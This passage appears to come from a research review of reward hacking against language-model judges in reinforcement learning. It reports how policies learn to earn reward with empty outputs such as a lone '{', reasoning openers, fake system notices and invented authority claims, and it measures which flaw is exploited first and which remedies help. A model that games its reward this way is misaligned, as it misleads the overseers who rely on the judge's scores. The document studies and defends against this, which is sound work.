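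Two versions of xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict directly, accepted at most 1.1 percent of the responses in each of the six categories reported in detail. Judges that wrote out their reasoning first generally did worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that a response can steer a judge's reasoning, and that it has less to influence when the judge writes none. They also credit xVerify's training, which focused on distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

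A direct verdict alone doesn't protect a judge from empty responses. The Llama 3 judges in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* wrote only YES or NO and accepted most of them. Training isn't enough either, as General-Verifier shows. Huang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a small model to check answers raised its false-positive rate for false claims of authority from 21.7 to 35.0 percent. xVerify and Multi-sub RM, which combine special training with a direct verdict, both did well, but two judges are too few to show that the combination protects them, especially as their training data also differed.

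Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8 percent of Zhao and colleagues' empty responses but only 1.2 percent of Huang and colleagues' worthless ones, on average. The template may explain much of the gap. Huang and colleagues say they added the question to the prompt for judges trained to check answers, so their general-purpose judges apparently didn't see it. In Zhao and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-72B also accepted between 0 and 2.8 percent on mathematics when the question was removed. The two studies used different responses too, so the template may not be the only reason for the gap.

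### Newer judges

In 2026, Lyu and colleagues audited two newer models before their experiments on which flaws a policy exploits first. They tried 14 worthless responses, each of a different kind, on 471 mathematics problems. The judge's template left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers.

| Judge | A lone symbol (%) | A reasoning opener (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69 | 86 |
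| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 84.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 1.5 |

Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the 14 responses on more than 1.5 percent of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly everything except one symbol, which it accepted on most problems. Its average acceptance rate across the 14 responses is only about 6 percent, but a policy that discovers that symbol would earn a reward on most problems without solving them. Qwen3.8's low rates may not carry over to other templates or to responses outside the 14.

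The results for the older Qwen2.5-7B show how much the rest of the template can matter. The model accepted the reasoning opener on 86 percent of problems here, but on only 12.1 percent of MATH problems when Zhao and colleagues used their template without the question. Their template asked for a 1 or a 0 instead of YES or NO and let the judge write before deciding. The problems also differed, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Leaving out the question is evidently not enough to make a judge safe.

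### Adding text to a real answer

All of these judges were tested on responses that contained no solution. A policy might instead write a complete but wrong solution and add something to win approval. This should be harder, because the judge can detect that the final answer contradicts the reference, which it can't do when the response has no answer.

Gupta and Joshi report that the most effective short strings found by testing the judges themselves produced false-positive rates above 90 percent on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, which they describe as an upper bound. When they appended realistic strings to responses, false-positive rates were 27.5 to 58 percent for judges based on Llama and at most 23 percent for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

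Even those lower rates may overstate the effect of the added text, because judges sometimes accept wrong solutions with nothing added. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers, also with nothing added, on MATH-500, a smaller set drawn from MATH.

Surface features can also count against an answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option without writing any text. Many are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. Each model had to choose the better of two answers. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99 to 42 percent. On another set of questions, where accuracy was 66 percent, adding an invented citation to the better answer lowered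 it to 41 percent, while adding one to the worse answer raised it to 81 percent.

Five language-model judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, also marked down emotional answers, padded answers and answers with invented citations. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured padded answers. A policy trained against the 2026 judges could score higher by avoiding these features, but not by adding them.

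In the tone test, both answers in each pair were meant to reach the correct result, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. The test therefore measured which answer judges preferred, not whether they would accept a wrong one. A language model did the emotional rewriting and may have made the text less clear, which would justify part of the drop. Judges may also be right to distrust an invented citation.

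In tests of citations, emotional tone, answer order and claims about what most people prefer, a typical decision model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24 percent of prompts. Repeating an identical prompt moved the probability by only 0.003. A reward based on the probability would pass these shifts on to the policy.

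## What policies learn when such a judge is their reward

A judge may accept an empty response most of the time, yet the policy may never produce one in training. The collapse in Zhao and colleagues' run proves that a policy can find such a flaw unaided. But a judge usually has several flaws, and tests on fixed responses don't show which one a policy will find. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which one before training.

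Their prediction uses a flaw's exposure, its propensity times its false-positive rate. Multiplied by the number of responses per training step, $N$, it gives the number of undeserved rewards the policy can expect per step at the start:

$$\text{exposure per step} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}.$$

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. If 4 percent of them are a lone "{" and the judge accepts 60 percent of those, the policy receives $256 \times 0.04 \times 0.60 = 6.1$ undeserved rewards per step. If another 0.3 percent are a second kind of empty response, which the judge accepts 90 percent of the time, that adds $256 \times 0.003 \times 0.90 = 0.7$. The policy is rewarded for "{" about nine times as often, even though the second kind would look more worrying in a test of the judge alone.

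### Planting flaws at known rates

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote empty responses on its own. Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 responses for the 14 kinds of empty response from their audit of judges and found 19, or about one every 36 steps at 256 responses per step.

The researchers therefore planted the flaws by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by empty responses. Each kind of empty response made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples. They made three such starting policies and rotated the rates, so that every kind appeared once at each rate. This separated the policy's propensity to produce each kind from the judge's false-positive rate for it. In ordinary training the two could rise together, for instance if a judge accepts a format that the policy already produces often.

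They then trained with GRPO for 300 steps, in 36 main runs:

| Group | Judges | Problems | Starting policies | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 4 | Hard and easy | 3 with planted flaws | 24 |
| Held out | 3 others | Hard | 3 with planted flaws | 9 |
| Control | 1 of the core judges | Hard | 3 without planted flaws | 3 |

A problem counted as hard if the original policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved it five to seven times. The judges ranged from half a billion to 35 billion parameters. On the policy's ordinary answers, the six judges the researchers checked had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and on wrong answers) between 93 and 99 percent.

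Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 other problems twice each. The researchers said the policy had begun to exploit a flaw once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

### Exposure picked the first flaw

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs, all of them on hard problems with planted flaws. In all 12, it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The table compares exposure with its two components. AUROC, measured on the core runs, is the chance that a flaw the policy exploited ranks above one it did not.

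| Predictor | Runs where it named the first exploited flaw (of 12) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 | 0.847 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited flaw ranked highest on neither component, only on their product.

The false-positive rate alone still has a high AUROC, probably because it rules out the many flaws that a judge almost never accepts. It is less useful for choosing among the flaws that a judge often accepts. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was no help, with an AUROC of 0.379, which means policies tended to exploit the more accurate judges.

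Those 12 runs are weaker evidence than 12 independent ones, because they started from only three policies. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more, each from its own starting policy. They planted only two flaws per policy, in 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples, and chose pairs of flaws for which exposure disagreed with one of its components. They recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

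| Judge | Planted flaw | Propensity (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Exposure per step | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that advanced algorithms confirmed the answer | 2.1 | 61 | 3.3 | Yes, at step 60 |
| | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.6 | 90 | 1.4 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A lone "{" | 2.5 | 69 | 4.3 | Yes, at step 40 |
| | Reasoning opener | 0.7 | 86 | 1.5 | No |
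| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.4 | 90 | 3.2 | Yes, at step 60 |
| | Fake system notice | 1.9 | 30 | 1.4 | No |

The second run of each pair had the same winner. In the first two pairs, the policy began with the flaw that the judge accepted less often. In the third, the policy began with the flaw that it wrote less often itself.

Exposure also predicted whether a policy would exploit any flaw. On hard problems, 12 of the 13 runs whose top flaw had an exposure of at least 1.92 per step ended in exploitation, and none of the eight below that level did. The researchers chose the 1.92 cut-off after seeing the results of the core runs, so the held-out judges are a better test. The cut-off correctly predicted the outcome in eight of nine runs with those judges.

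Higher exposure also brought exploitation sooner. For the first flaw in each run, the researchers fitted

$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03 \log x,$$

where $x$ is the exposure per step and $t$ is the step at which exploitation begins. An exposure of 6.1 gives about step 43. An exposure of 0.7 gives about step 410, well after these runs ended. A longer run might therefore have turned up flaws that seemed harmless within 300 steps. The slope is close to −1, as it would be if a policy needed a roughly fixed number of undeserved rewards before a flaw took off. The actual number varied, from 234 to 804.

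### Why the policy exploited only hard problems

The core runs cover every combination of four judges, three starting policies and two sets of problems, which gives 12 pairs of runs that differ only in difficulty. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some flaws had an exposure as high as 9.4 on easy problems and still didn't spread.

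The reason lies in how GRPO compares responses. In a group of eight responses of which the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted response has the advantage

$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

This is the earlier formula $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ with a factor of 7/8 under the root, which appears when the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by seven instead of eight. Early in training, the judges that policies could exploit accepted about 20 percent of responses to hard problems and 65 percent of responses to easy ones. An accepted response then has these advantages:

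$$q = 0.20: \quad \sqrt{\frac{7 \times 0.80}{8 \times 0.20}} = 1.87, \qquad q = 0.65: \quad \sqrt{\frac{7 \times 0.35}{8 \times 0.65}} = 0.69.$$

An accepted "{" therefore pushes the policy 2.7 times as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one. It is often one of very few rewarded responses on a hard problem, while most of the group has also passed on an easy one.

Rejections widen the gap. A rejected response has the advantage $-\sqrt{7q/(8(1-q))}$, which is −0.47 on the hard problems and −1.27 on the easy ones. If the judge accepts "{" 60 percent of the time, its average advantage is

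$$0.6 \times 1.87 - 0.4 \times 0.47 \approx 0.9$$

on hard problems and

$$0.6 \times 0.69 - 0.4 \times 1.27 \approx -0.1$$

on easy ones. Training thus makes "{" more common in the first case and slightly less common in the second, although the judge accepts it equally often. On easy problems an honest attempt is simply a better bet. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for this effect, the AUROC on the core runs rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

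Dividing by the standard deviation is only part of the cause. Without that division, as in Dr. GRPO, an accepted response would still have had an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources. The difference in acceptance rates remained within a single source, but nobody trained on hard and easy problems from one source alone.

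### Blocking one flaw and switching to another

In four further runs, the researchers repeated core runs but automatically rejected one kind of empty response. They chose cases where exposure and the false-positive rate predicted different winners once that kind was blocked. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate in none.

In two of these runs they blocked the flaw that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same flaw as it had in the original run. In the other two they blocked the flaw that the policy had originally exploited. Both times the policy found another flaw to exploit, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original run.

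The failed prediction came from one of these last two runs. A fake system notice ranked first by exposure, and the judge accepted it 30 percent of the time. But the judge also accepted 26 percent of the policy's responses overall, so the notice had almost no advantage and never spread. A claim of authority, which ranked third by exposure, spread instead.

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can't predict what happens after the first flaw has spread. In six of the runs, the policy later began exploiting a second flaw, and each time the judge accepted the second more often than the first. With Qwen2.5-7B as judge, for example, the policy first learned to answer "{", which the judge accepts 69 percent of the time. Once nearly every response in a group is "{", the group's average acceptance is also about 69 percent, so another "{" gains nothing on average. A reasoning opener still gains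 on average, because the judge accepts it 86 percent of the time. It appeared as a second exploit 10 steps after "{" in one run and 130 steps after it in the other, and had replaced "{" by the end of both.

A second flaw can replace the first only if the policy still produces it. In one run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the judge accepted the claim about unnamed theorems at a higher rate than the first flaw, but the policy had already stopped producing that claim, so the first flaw stayed. How often the policy produces a flaw therefore matters most at the beginning, and the judge's false-positive rate matters more later.

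### The more accurate judge was the one exploited

Lyu and colleagues' planted flaws made exploitation much more likely. Their three control runs showed no exploitation. In a separate check, the policy without planted flaws didn't show any either, and wrote only five empty responses in 76,800. But policies can find exploits without planted flaws, as one did with "{" in Huang and colleagues' study.

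They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a two-stage check. A rule-based program compared each answer with the reference, and a language model rechecked the answers that the program rejected. The language model was either the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen or a version of it that they had fine-tuned to check answers. On the rejected answers, fine-tuning raised precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall (the share of right answers accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62.

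The fine-tuned judge was the better checker but did worse in training. After about 450 iterations its reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had started to output a single character or long stretches of gibberish. With the original judge, the reward and GPT-4o's assessment stayed close. The table gives the best average score that each policy reached on six mathematics benchmarks.

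| Source of reward | Best average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Rule-based program alone | 55.0 |
| Program plus original judge | 57.3 |
| Program plus fine-tuned judge | 55.6 |

Yet the original judge had also accepted many worthless responses in tests. Huang and colleagues suggested that their policy was too weak to exploit it. Lyu and colleagues' runs point to a simpler explanation, that the original judge was harder to exploit. They trained identical starting policies against the same two judges, and the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three hard-problem runs but the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems and the original on 13 percent. The rates in Huang and colleagues' tests were much closer, at 29.5 and 23.6 percent, because they average over several empty symbols, whereas a policy needs only one that works.

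The two judges used different templates, however. In both studies the fine-tuned judge saw the question, while the original judge saw only the reference answer and the response. Zhao and colleagues found that including the question can greatly raise the number of empty responses a judge accepts. Some of the weakness that looks like a result of fine-tuning may therefore come from the template. Running each judge with the other's template would separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the template.

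### How far the results carry over to slot-filling judges

Most of Lyu and colleagues' judges weren't slot-filling judges in the strict sense. Six of the seven could write between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens before or around their verdict, so a response could have won approval by misleading the judge's reasoning. The seventh, xVerify, could write at most 16 tokens, including its verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect". The policy never exploited xVerify, which is unsurprising because xVerify accepted each planted response on at most 0.4 percent of problems. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy against a larger version of xVerify, and the reward xVerify gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

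*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges were safer to train against when they reasoned before giving a verdict than when they answered directly. It fine-tuned both kinds of judge from Qwen3-1.7B, trained policies against each, and had a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, assess the policies independently. Policies trained against the judges without reasoning gained reward faster, but their independent scores fell to a very low level. Policies trained against the reasoning judges reached a higher peak, then also declined, but by less.

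The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. xVerify compares a response with a known correct answer, whereas this study concerns tasks without a checkable answer, where a judge has less to base its verdict on. xVerify's special training may also contribute to the disagreement.

The form of the reward also differs. Exposure counts accepted responses, which makes sense when the reward is one or zero. If the reward is a slot-filling judge's margin or renormalised score, a response only has to score above its group's average to be reinforced, so the policy could learn to use a favoured phrase long before any response containing it passes. Exposure as Lyu and colleagues define it would not capture this, and they didn't test continuous rewards.

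The evidence is also limited to one small policy, 300 training steps and mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A larger policy may find exploits outside the 14 kinds that the researchers looked for, and in other subjects a wrong answer can be persuasive, unlike "{".

### Image generators rewarded by answer words

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards. One of them, ORM, is closer to a true slot-filling reward because it uses the probability that a model gives to particular answer words when it checks whether an image matches its description.

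Training an image generator against ORM steadily raised the generator's ORM score, while scores for visual appeal and image quality from other models fell. The images often had duplicated limbs or objects that ran into each other. ORM's scores barely reflected such faults, so a generator lost almost no reward by producing them. On 202 pairs of images, one with visible faults and one without, ORM scored the clean image higher in 39 cases, the faulty one higher in 14, and both the same in 149.

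Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. The one in *Correlated Proxies* requires the generator to end up worse than it started, but by GPT-4o's ratings it improved. During ORM training, the ratings for how well the images matched their descriptions rose from 0.24 to 0.32, and those for realism rose from 0.36 to 0.48. The faults also appeared under rewards that don't read answer words, so they aren't specific to slot-filling judges.

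Hong and colleagues then added a second reward to ORM, and this one is plainly a slot-filling judge. They asked a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic faults and used the renormalised probability of "no" as the reward. With both rewards, GPT-4o's rating of the images' realism rose further, to 0.56. The generator may still have exploited some flaw in the new judge, but if so, that didn't lower the independent ratings.

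An automatic search produced the wording of the new judge's prompt. The search began with a one-line question about whether anything in the image looked unrealistic and ended with a longer instruction that lists lighting, object placement and blending errors and tells the judge to ignore deliberate artistic style. Hong and colleagues' training results are for the optimised wording. Also training the same generator with the original question would have shown whether wording affects what the generator learns to exploit.

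### The missing comparison between templates

No published experiment appears to have trained the same policy against the same slot-filling judge with different templates or label words. That would be the most direct test of whether sensitivity to wording makes a judge exploitable. Existing studies either test different wordings on fixed responses or study exploitation with the wording fixed.

The closest experiment is *Motif*, in which Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a video game about exploring a dungeon full of monsters. They showed Llama 2 pairs of messages from the game, asked which described the better event, and trained a reward model on its choices. The agents' reward combined this model's score with the game's own reward for completing a task.

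In one task the agent had to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. With the default wording of Llama 2's prompt, the agent rarely left the first level. It killed a particular monster and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near another monster until that monster looked like the oracle, and the game marked the task as complete. With a second prompt that had nearly the same meaning, the agent went down into the dungeon and searched for the real oracle. The rewording made no significant difference when the task was to maximise the game score.

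This is the best evidence that rewording a judge's prompt can determine whether a policy cheats, but it doesn't show that a policy can learn to exploit a quirk of the wording. The agent exploited the game's own check rather than Llama 2, whose preferences only made the agent more or less likely to discover the trick. Llama 2 also reasoned before each choice, its choices reached the agent only through a separate reward model, and the researchers tried just one alternative wording.

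Other comparisons measured how well policies learned, but not whether they exploited the reward. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents to open apps on a simulated Android phone. The reward came from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They scored the screen against descriptions of the correct goal and of other goals, turned the scores into probabilities, and rewarded the agent when the correct goal's probability passed a threshold. This resembles renormalising a slot-filling judge's score and applying a threshold, though CLIP doesn't fill in a blank.

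The researchers trained agents under four templates, which ranged from "Open" plus the app's name to a phrase describing a screenshot of the app on Android. The more descriptive templates produced agents better at the actual task. The researchers suspect that CLIP handles descriptions of a finished state better than commands because it learned from image captions. In their main experiments, true performance rose along with the reward, and they saw no reward hacking. The template affected what the agents learned, probably by making the reward more or less accurate.

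*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used a judge much closer to the slot-filling kind. The judge chose the better of two summaries from the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", and a reward model learned from those choices. The study trained two policies with different judge prompts, which agreed with people's choices 76.1 and 78.0 percent of the time. The policy trained with the second prompt had a significantly higher win rate. However, the second prompt also added step-by-step reasoning, so the prompts differed in more than wording, and two policies are too few to establish a trend.

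In robotics, *TOPReward* shows that a template can damage a reward before any training begins. The paper measures how closely the log probability of "True" follows a robot's progress through a video of a successful task. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the average rank correlation with time was 0.945 with the plain prompt but 0.500 with the same prompt in the model's chat format. With Molmo2-8B, it fell from 0.652 to 0.523.

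However, they trained robot policies under only one wording, using the reward to weight each step of 50 recorded demonstrations per task. The resulting policies beat ordinary imitation on all six tasks. When picking up a cube, for example, they succeeded in all ten attempts, compared with seven for ordinary imitation. But the judge never scored the policies' own attempts during training, so the policies could not learn what else it might accept.

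Exposure can be used to estimate what a proper comparison would find. Two runs that start from the same policy have the same initial propensities, so changing the template can change initial exposure only through the false-positive rate. Qwen2.5-7B accepted a reasoning opener on 86 percent of problems under the template that Lyu and colleagues used and on 12.1 percent under one of Zhao and colleagues' templates, although the two studies used different problems. If the opener made up 4 percent of a policy's responses, its exposure would be 8.8 per step under the first template and 1.2 under the second. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs on hard problems, policies exploited the judge only when the top flaw's exposure was at least 1.92, a level the opener would reach only under the first template. Under the second, it could still spread later if another flaw spread first, as a flaw with an exposure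 of 1.2 did in one of their runs with two planted flaws.

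## Remedies and what each one fixes

Some remedies keep a judge's verdicts steady when the wording changes, and others stop the judge from accepting worthless responses. Researchers have rarely tested either kind on the other problem, so parts of this table are inferences from how each remedy works.

| Remedy | Sensitivity to wording | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Removes shifts that all responses share | Helps only where a lenient template lets bad responses pass |
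| Averaging over templates | Reduces it | Weakens flaws that only some templates have |
| A random template for each call | Leaves single verdicts unsteady | No known test |
| Retraining the judge on worthless responses | No known test | Large reductions in tests |
| A dedicated answer checker | No known test | Low for xVerify, high for some others |

### Subtracting the template's offset

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, treat a template's bias toward one label word as an error that the user can measure and remove. Their method, *contextual calibration*, measures the bias by putting a text without content, such as "N/A", into the template. Nothing in "N/A" favors one label over another, so any bias in the model's output must come from the template, the solved examples or the label words.

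In their example, the prompt contains one negative and one positive film review, and the label words are Positive and Negative. The method then works as follows, with an invented review in the second step:

1. Put "N/A" where the review would go. GPT-3 gives Positive a renormalised probability of 0.618, which leaves 0.382 for Negative.
2. Put in a real review. Suppose Positive gets 0.58 and Negative 0.42, so the uncalibrated verdict is Positive.
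3. Divide each probability by the one for "N/A". Positive becomes $0.58/0.618 = 0.94$ and Negative becomes $0.42/0.382 = 1.10$.
4. Choose the larger result, which is now Negative.

With two label words, this is the same as subtracting the margin for "N/A" from every other margin:

$$m_{\text{calibrated}} = m - m_{\text{N/A}}.$$

Here $m_{\text{N/A}} = \log(0.618/0.382) = 0.48$ and the review's margin is $\log(0.58/0.42) = 0.32$, so the calibrated margin is $-0.16$. Holtzman and colleagues' correction for common words also divides by a neutral probability, but it computes that probability from a short neutral prompt instead of the full template.

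Calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on AG's News from 43.9 to 73.9 percent when the prompt contained no examples, but accuracy on RTE stayed at 57.8 percent. Across 15 prompt formats for film reviews, calibration raised both the average and the worst accuracy and narrowed the spread. Zhao and colleagues say that calibration reduces the need to search for a good prompt but doesn't remove it.

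The choice of neutral text also affects accuracy. On film reviews with one example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5 percent without calibration, 69.1 with "the" as the neutral text, 74.2 with "N/A" and 79.4 with "the man." If the template added the same offset to every text, all three should have worked equally well.

Calibration can't remove an effect that varies with the response. In the earlier illustration of four responses, a lenient template adds 0.6 to every margin and a favoured phrase adds 0.8 to response B. If "N/A" also gets a margin of 0.6, calibration brings the margins of A, B, C and D back to +1.0, −0.2, −0.5 and −1.5, and only A passes. But B still scores above C, even though C is the better response. If C had used the phrase too, its calibrated margin would be $-0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3$, and the judge would accept it.

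Calibration changes nothing for a policy trained on raw margins with GRPO, because GRPO already removes the offset when it subtracts the group's mean. With accept-or-reject rewards, calibration can stop a lenient template from letting B and C pass, but it leaves the phrase as useful as before.

### Why "N/A" is a poor zero for a judge

A film review that just says "N/A" is neither positive nor negative, but "N/A" is a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. A good judge should reject that answer firmly, and calibration would treat this correct rejection as bias.

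If a good judge gives "N/A" a margin of −3, calibration adds 3 to every margin, so a wrong answer at −2 moves to +1 and passes. If a bad judge gives "N/A" a margin of +2, calibration subtracts 2 from every margin, so a right answer at +1.5 fails while a lone "{" at +2.5 still passes. One of the three neutral inputs that Zhao and colleagues average in their experiments is the empty string, which some policies learn to send as their response.

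*Batch Calibration* (2023) found a related failure on QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both texts, the model favoured the label meaning that one text follows from the other, probably because the two looked alike. A judge that compares a response with a reference answer could have the same bias if the user replaced both with "N/A".

Labelled responses give a safer estimate of the offset. For one film-review prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that raising the threshold for Positive from 0.50 to 0.68 gave 94 percent accuracy. A judge's operator can set the threshold the same way, using right and wrong answers like those the policy writes.

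### Averaging over templates and label words

If templates make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. The simplest case is a preference for the letter A. Let $j$ be the margin the judge would give without that preference, and let $a$ be the amount the preference adds when A means accept. The margin is $j + a$ when A means accept and $j - a$ when B does, so the average is $j$. This requires a second call, and it doesn't fully cancel a preference whose size changes when the letters swap places. Jang and colleagues' isolated judgment held up better when the label words were reversed, but it requires access to the model's hidden states.

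Schick and Schütze built averaging into their few-shot method, *pattern-exploiting training* (PET). They fine-tuned separate models for each template, averaged the models' scores for each label, used the averages to label a large set of unlabelled texts, and trained one ordinary classifier on those texts. For MNLI they combined two templates with two sets of label words, so they averaged over both templates and label words. The table shows percentage accuracy with ten labelled examples.

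| Task | Worst single template | Best single template | Average of all | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 39.6 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 52.9 |
| AG's News | 82.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 87.5 |
| Yahoo | 50.2 | 63.6 | 62.8 | 63.8 |
| MNLI | 36.4 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 41.8 |

The average across templates came within a point of the best template or beat it. This is useful because ten examples are too few to identify the best template in advance. Weighting templates by their accuracy before fine-tuning made no clear difference. The extra computation is mainly in training, since the final classifier is a single model.

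Chat judges require the extra work on every verdict instead. Subasic and colleagues tried several ways of combining the verdicts from their five wordings and measured the correlation with human ratings on three datasets.

| Dataset | Best single wording | Most common verdict | Average | Verdicts with over 50% agreement | Same, with the average as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
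| Topical-Chat | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The researchers favour the fourth method, which requires more than half of the wordings to agree. But on tasks with more than two possible verdicts, only 58.7 percent of items reach that majority. The method apparently leaves out the rest, which are probably harder, so part of its lead comes from scoring easier items. When they scored those remaining items with the average, the correlation fell below that of plain averaging on two of the three datasets. Plain averaging is therefore the better choice for a judge that has to score everything.

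To save calls, they also trained a small classifier to predict from the prompt and the input whether the first verdict would match the consensus. The judge runs the other wordings only if the classifier predicts a mismatch. They report that this recovers 86 percent of the full method's decisions with about two calls per item instead of five.

The estimate of two calls looks too low for the tasks that need averaging most. The classifier recognises 69.4 percent of the items whose first verdict matches the consensus, and the calculation assumes that the judge can stop after one call on 69.4 percent of all items. That would be right only if every first verdict matched. On tasks with more than two verdicts, just 44 percent do. The classifier also wrongly waves through 14.9 percent of the others, so the judge would stop early on

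$$0.44 \times 0.694 + 0.56 \times 0.149 = 0.39$$

of the items. With an average of 4.25 calls on the rest, the cost is about three calls per item.

Subasic and colleagues also point out that they didn't compare their method with asking the same question several times using the same amount of compute. Some of the gain may come from repeated judging rather than varied wording.

### When every template accepts the same empty response

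Averaging across templates removes only the errors that differ between them. If five templates all give a lone "{" a margin of about +2, the average is also about +2, and the policy still gets the reward.

Voting can even make matters worse. Suppose each of five templates accepts an empty response with probability 0.6, independently of the others. At least three of them accept it with probability

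$$10 \times 0.6^3 \times 0.4^2 + 5 \times 0.6^4 \times 0.4 + 0.6^5 = 0.68.$$

At an acceptance probability of 0.3, the same vote would lower the rate to 0.16. A majority vote strengthens whatever most templates already do, so it reduces rare errors but increases common ones.

Requiring all five templates to accept is stricter. In the first case the rate falls to $0.6^5 = 0.08$. But if each template accepts correct answers 95 percent of the time, all five accept them only 77 percent of the time. The rule also removes few false positives if the templates make their mistakes on the same problems, which is likely when they share a model.

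Averaging the margin across templates can protect against a flaw that depends on the wording. If a phrase adds 0.8 to the margin under one template and nothing under four others, it adds only 0.16 to the average. Nobody has measured how common such flaws are. When one template is much safer than another, using the safer one works better than averaging the two. For example, removing the question made Qwen2.5-72B reject nearly all empty responses to mathematics problems.

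### Drawing a template at random for each call

A remedy that takes less compute is to use one template per call and keep changing it. Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe this as a defence in their toolkit AgentTune, arguing that a policy can't fit a fixed prompt if the template keeps changing. No experiment appears to have measured whether this reduces reward hacking. Their language-model judge is meant mainly for evaluation after training, because calling a judge for every response slows training.

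Over many calls, a response's average reward under rotation equals its average over the templates. Rotation should therefore weaken the same flaws as averaging over five templates does, with a fifth as many judge calls. Experiments by Egashira and colleagues indirectly support this, since models learned to exploit a faulty rule when it always applied but not when it applied half the time. A phrase that works under only one template in five might be too unreliable for a policy to learn, but a phrase that exploits a flaw shared by all the templates would work every time.

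Rotation also adds noise that a fixed template doesn't. In GRPO, an offset shared by every response in a group cancels out. If each response gets its own template, two identical responses can differ by 0.6 in margin because one was scored with a more lenient template, and the algorithm will reinforce one and discourage the other. Drawing one template per question and using it for the whole group would avoid this.

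AgentTune's second defence is a fixed rule that caps the judge's score at 0.2 when a response shares no words with the documents the policy retrieved. The rule doesn't depend on the judge's wording. It would catch a lone "{", but a policy could get around it by copying a few words from the documents.

### Teaching a judge that an opening line isn't an answer

Retraining goes after the false positives directly. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues started from the 160,000 examples that other researchers had used to train Multi-sub RM. Each example has a question, a reference answer, a model's response and a YES or NO label from Qwen2.5-72B. They then added 20,000 worthless responses in three steps:

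1. They picked 20,000 of the questions at random and had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step.
2. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually announces a plan, such as finding two sets and then their intersection.
3. They labelled all of these sentences NO.

They checked that none of the sentences matched the ten empty responses in their test, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples to produce what they call Master-RMs. The table compares the Master-RMs with the model they were fine-tuned from and with Multi-sub RM. Agreement is kappa against human verdicts on 500 ordinary responses, and VerifyBench-Hard is a set of difficult cases for judges that see a reference answer.

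| Judge | Average false-positive rate (%) | Highest (%) | Agreement with humans | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no retraining | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 | 80.2 |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 | 82.5 |
| Master-RM (7B) | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 84.4 |
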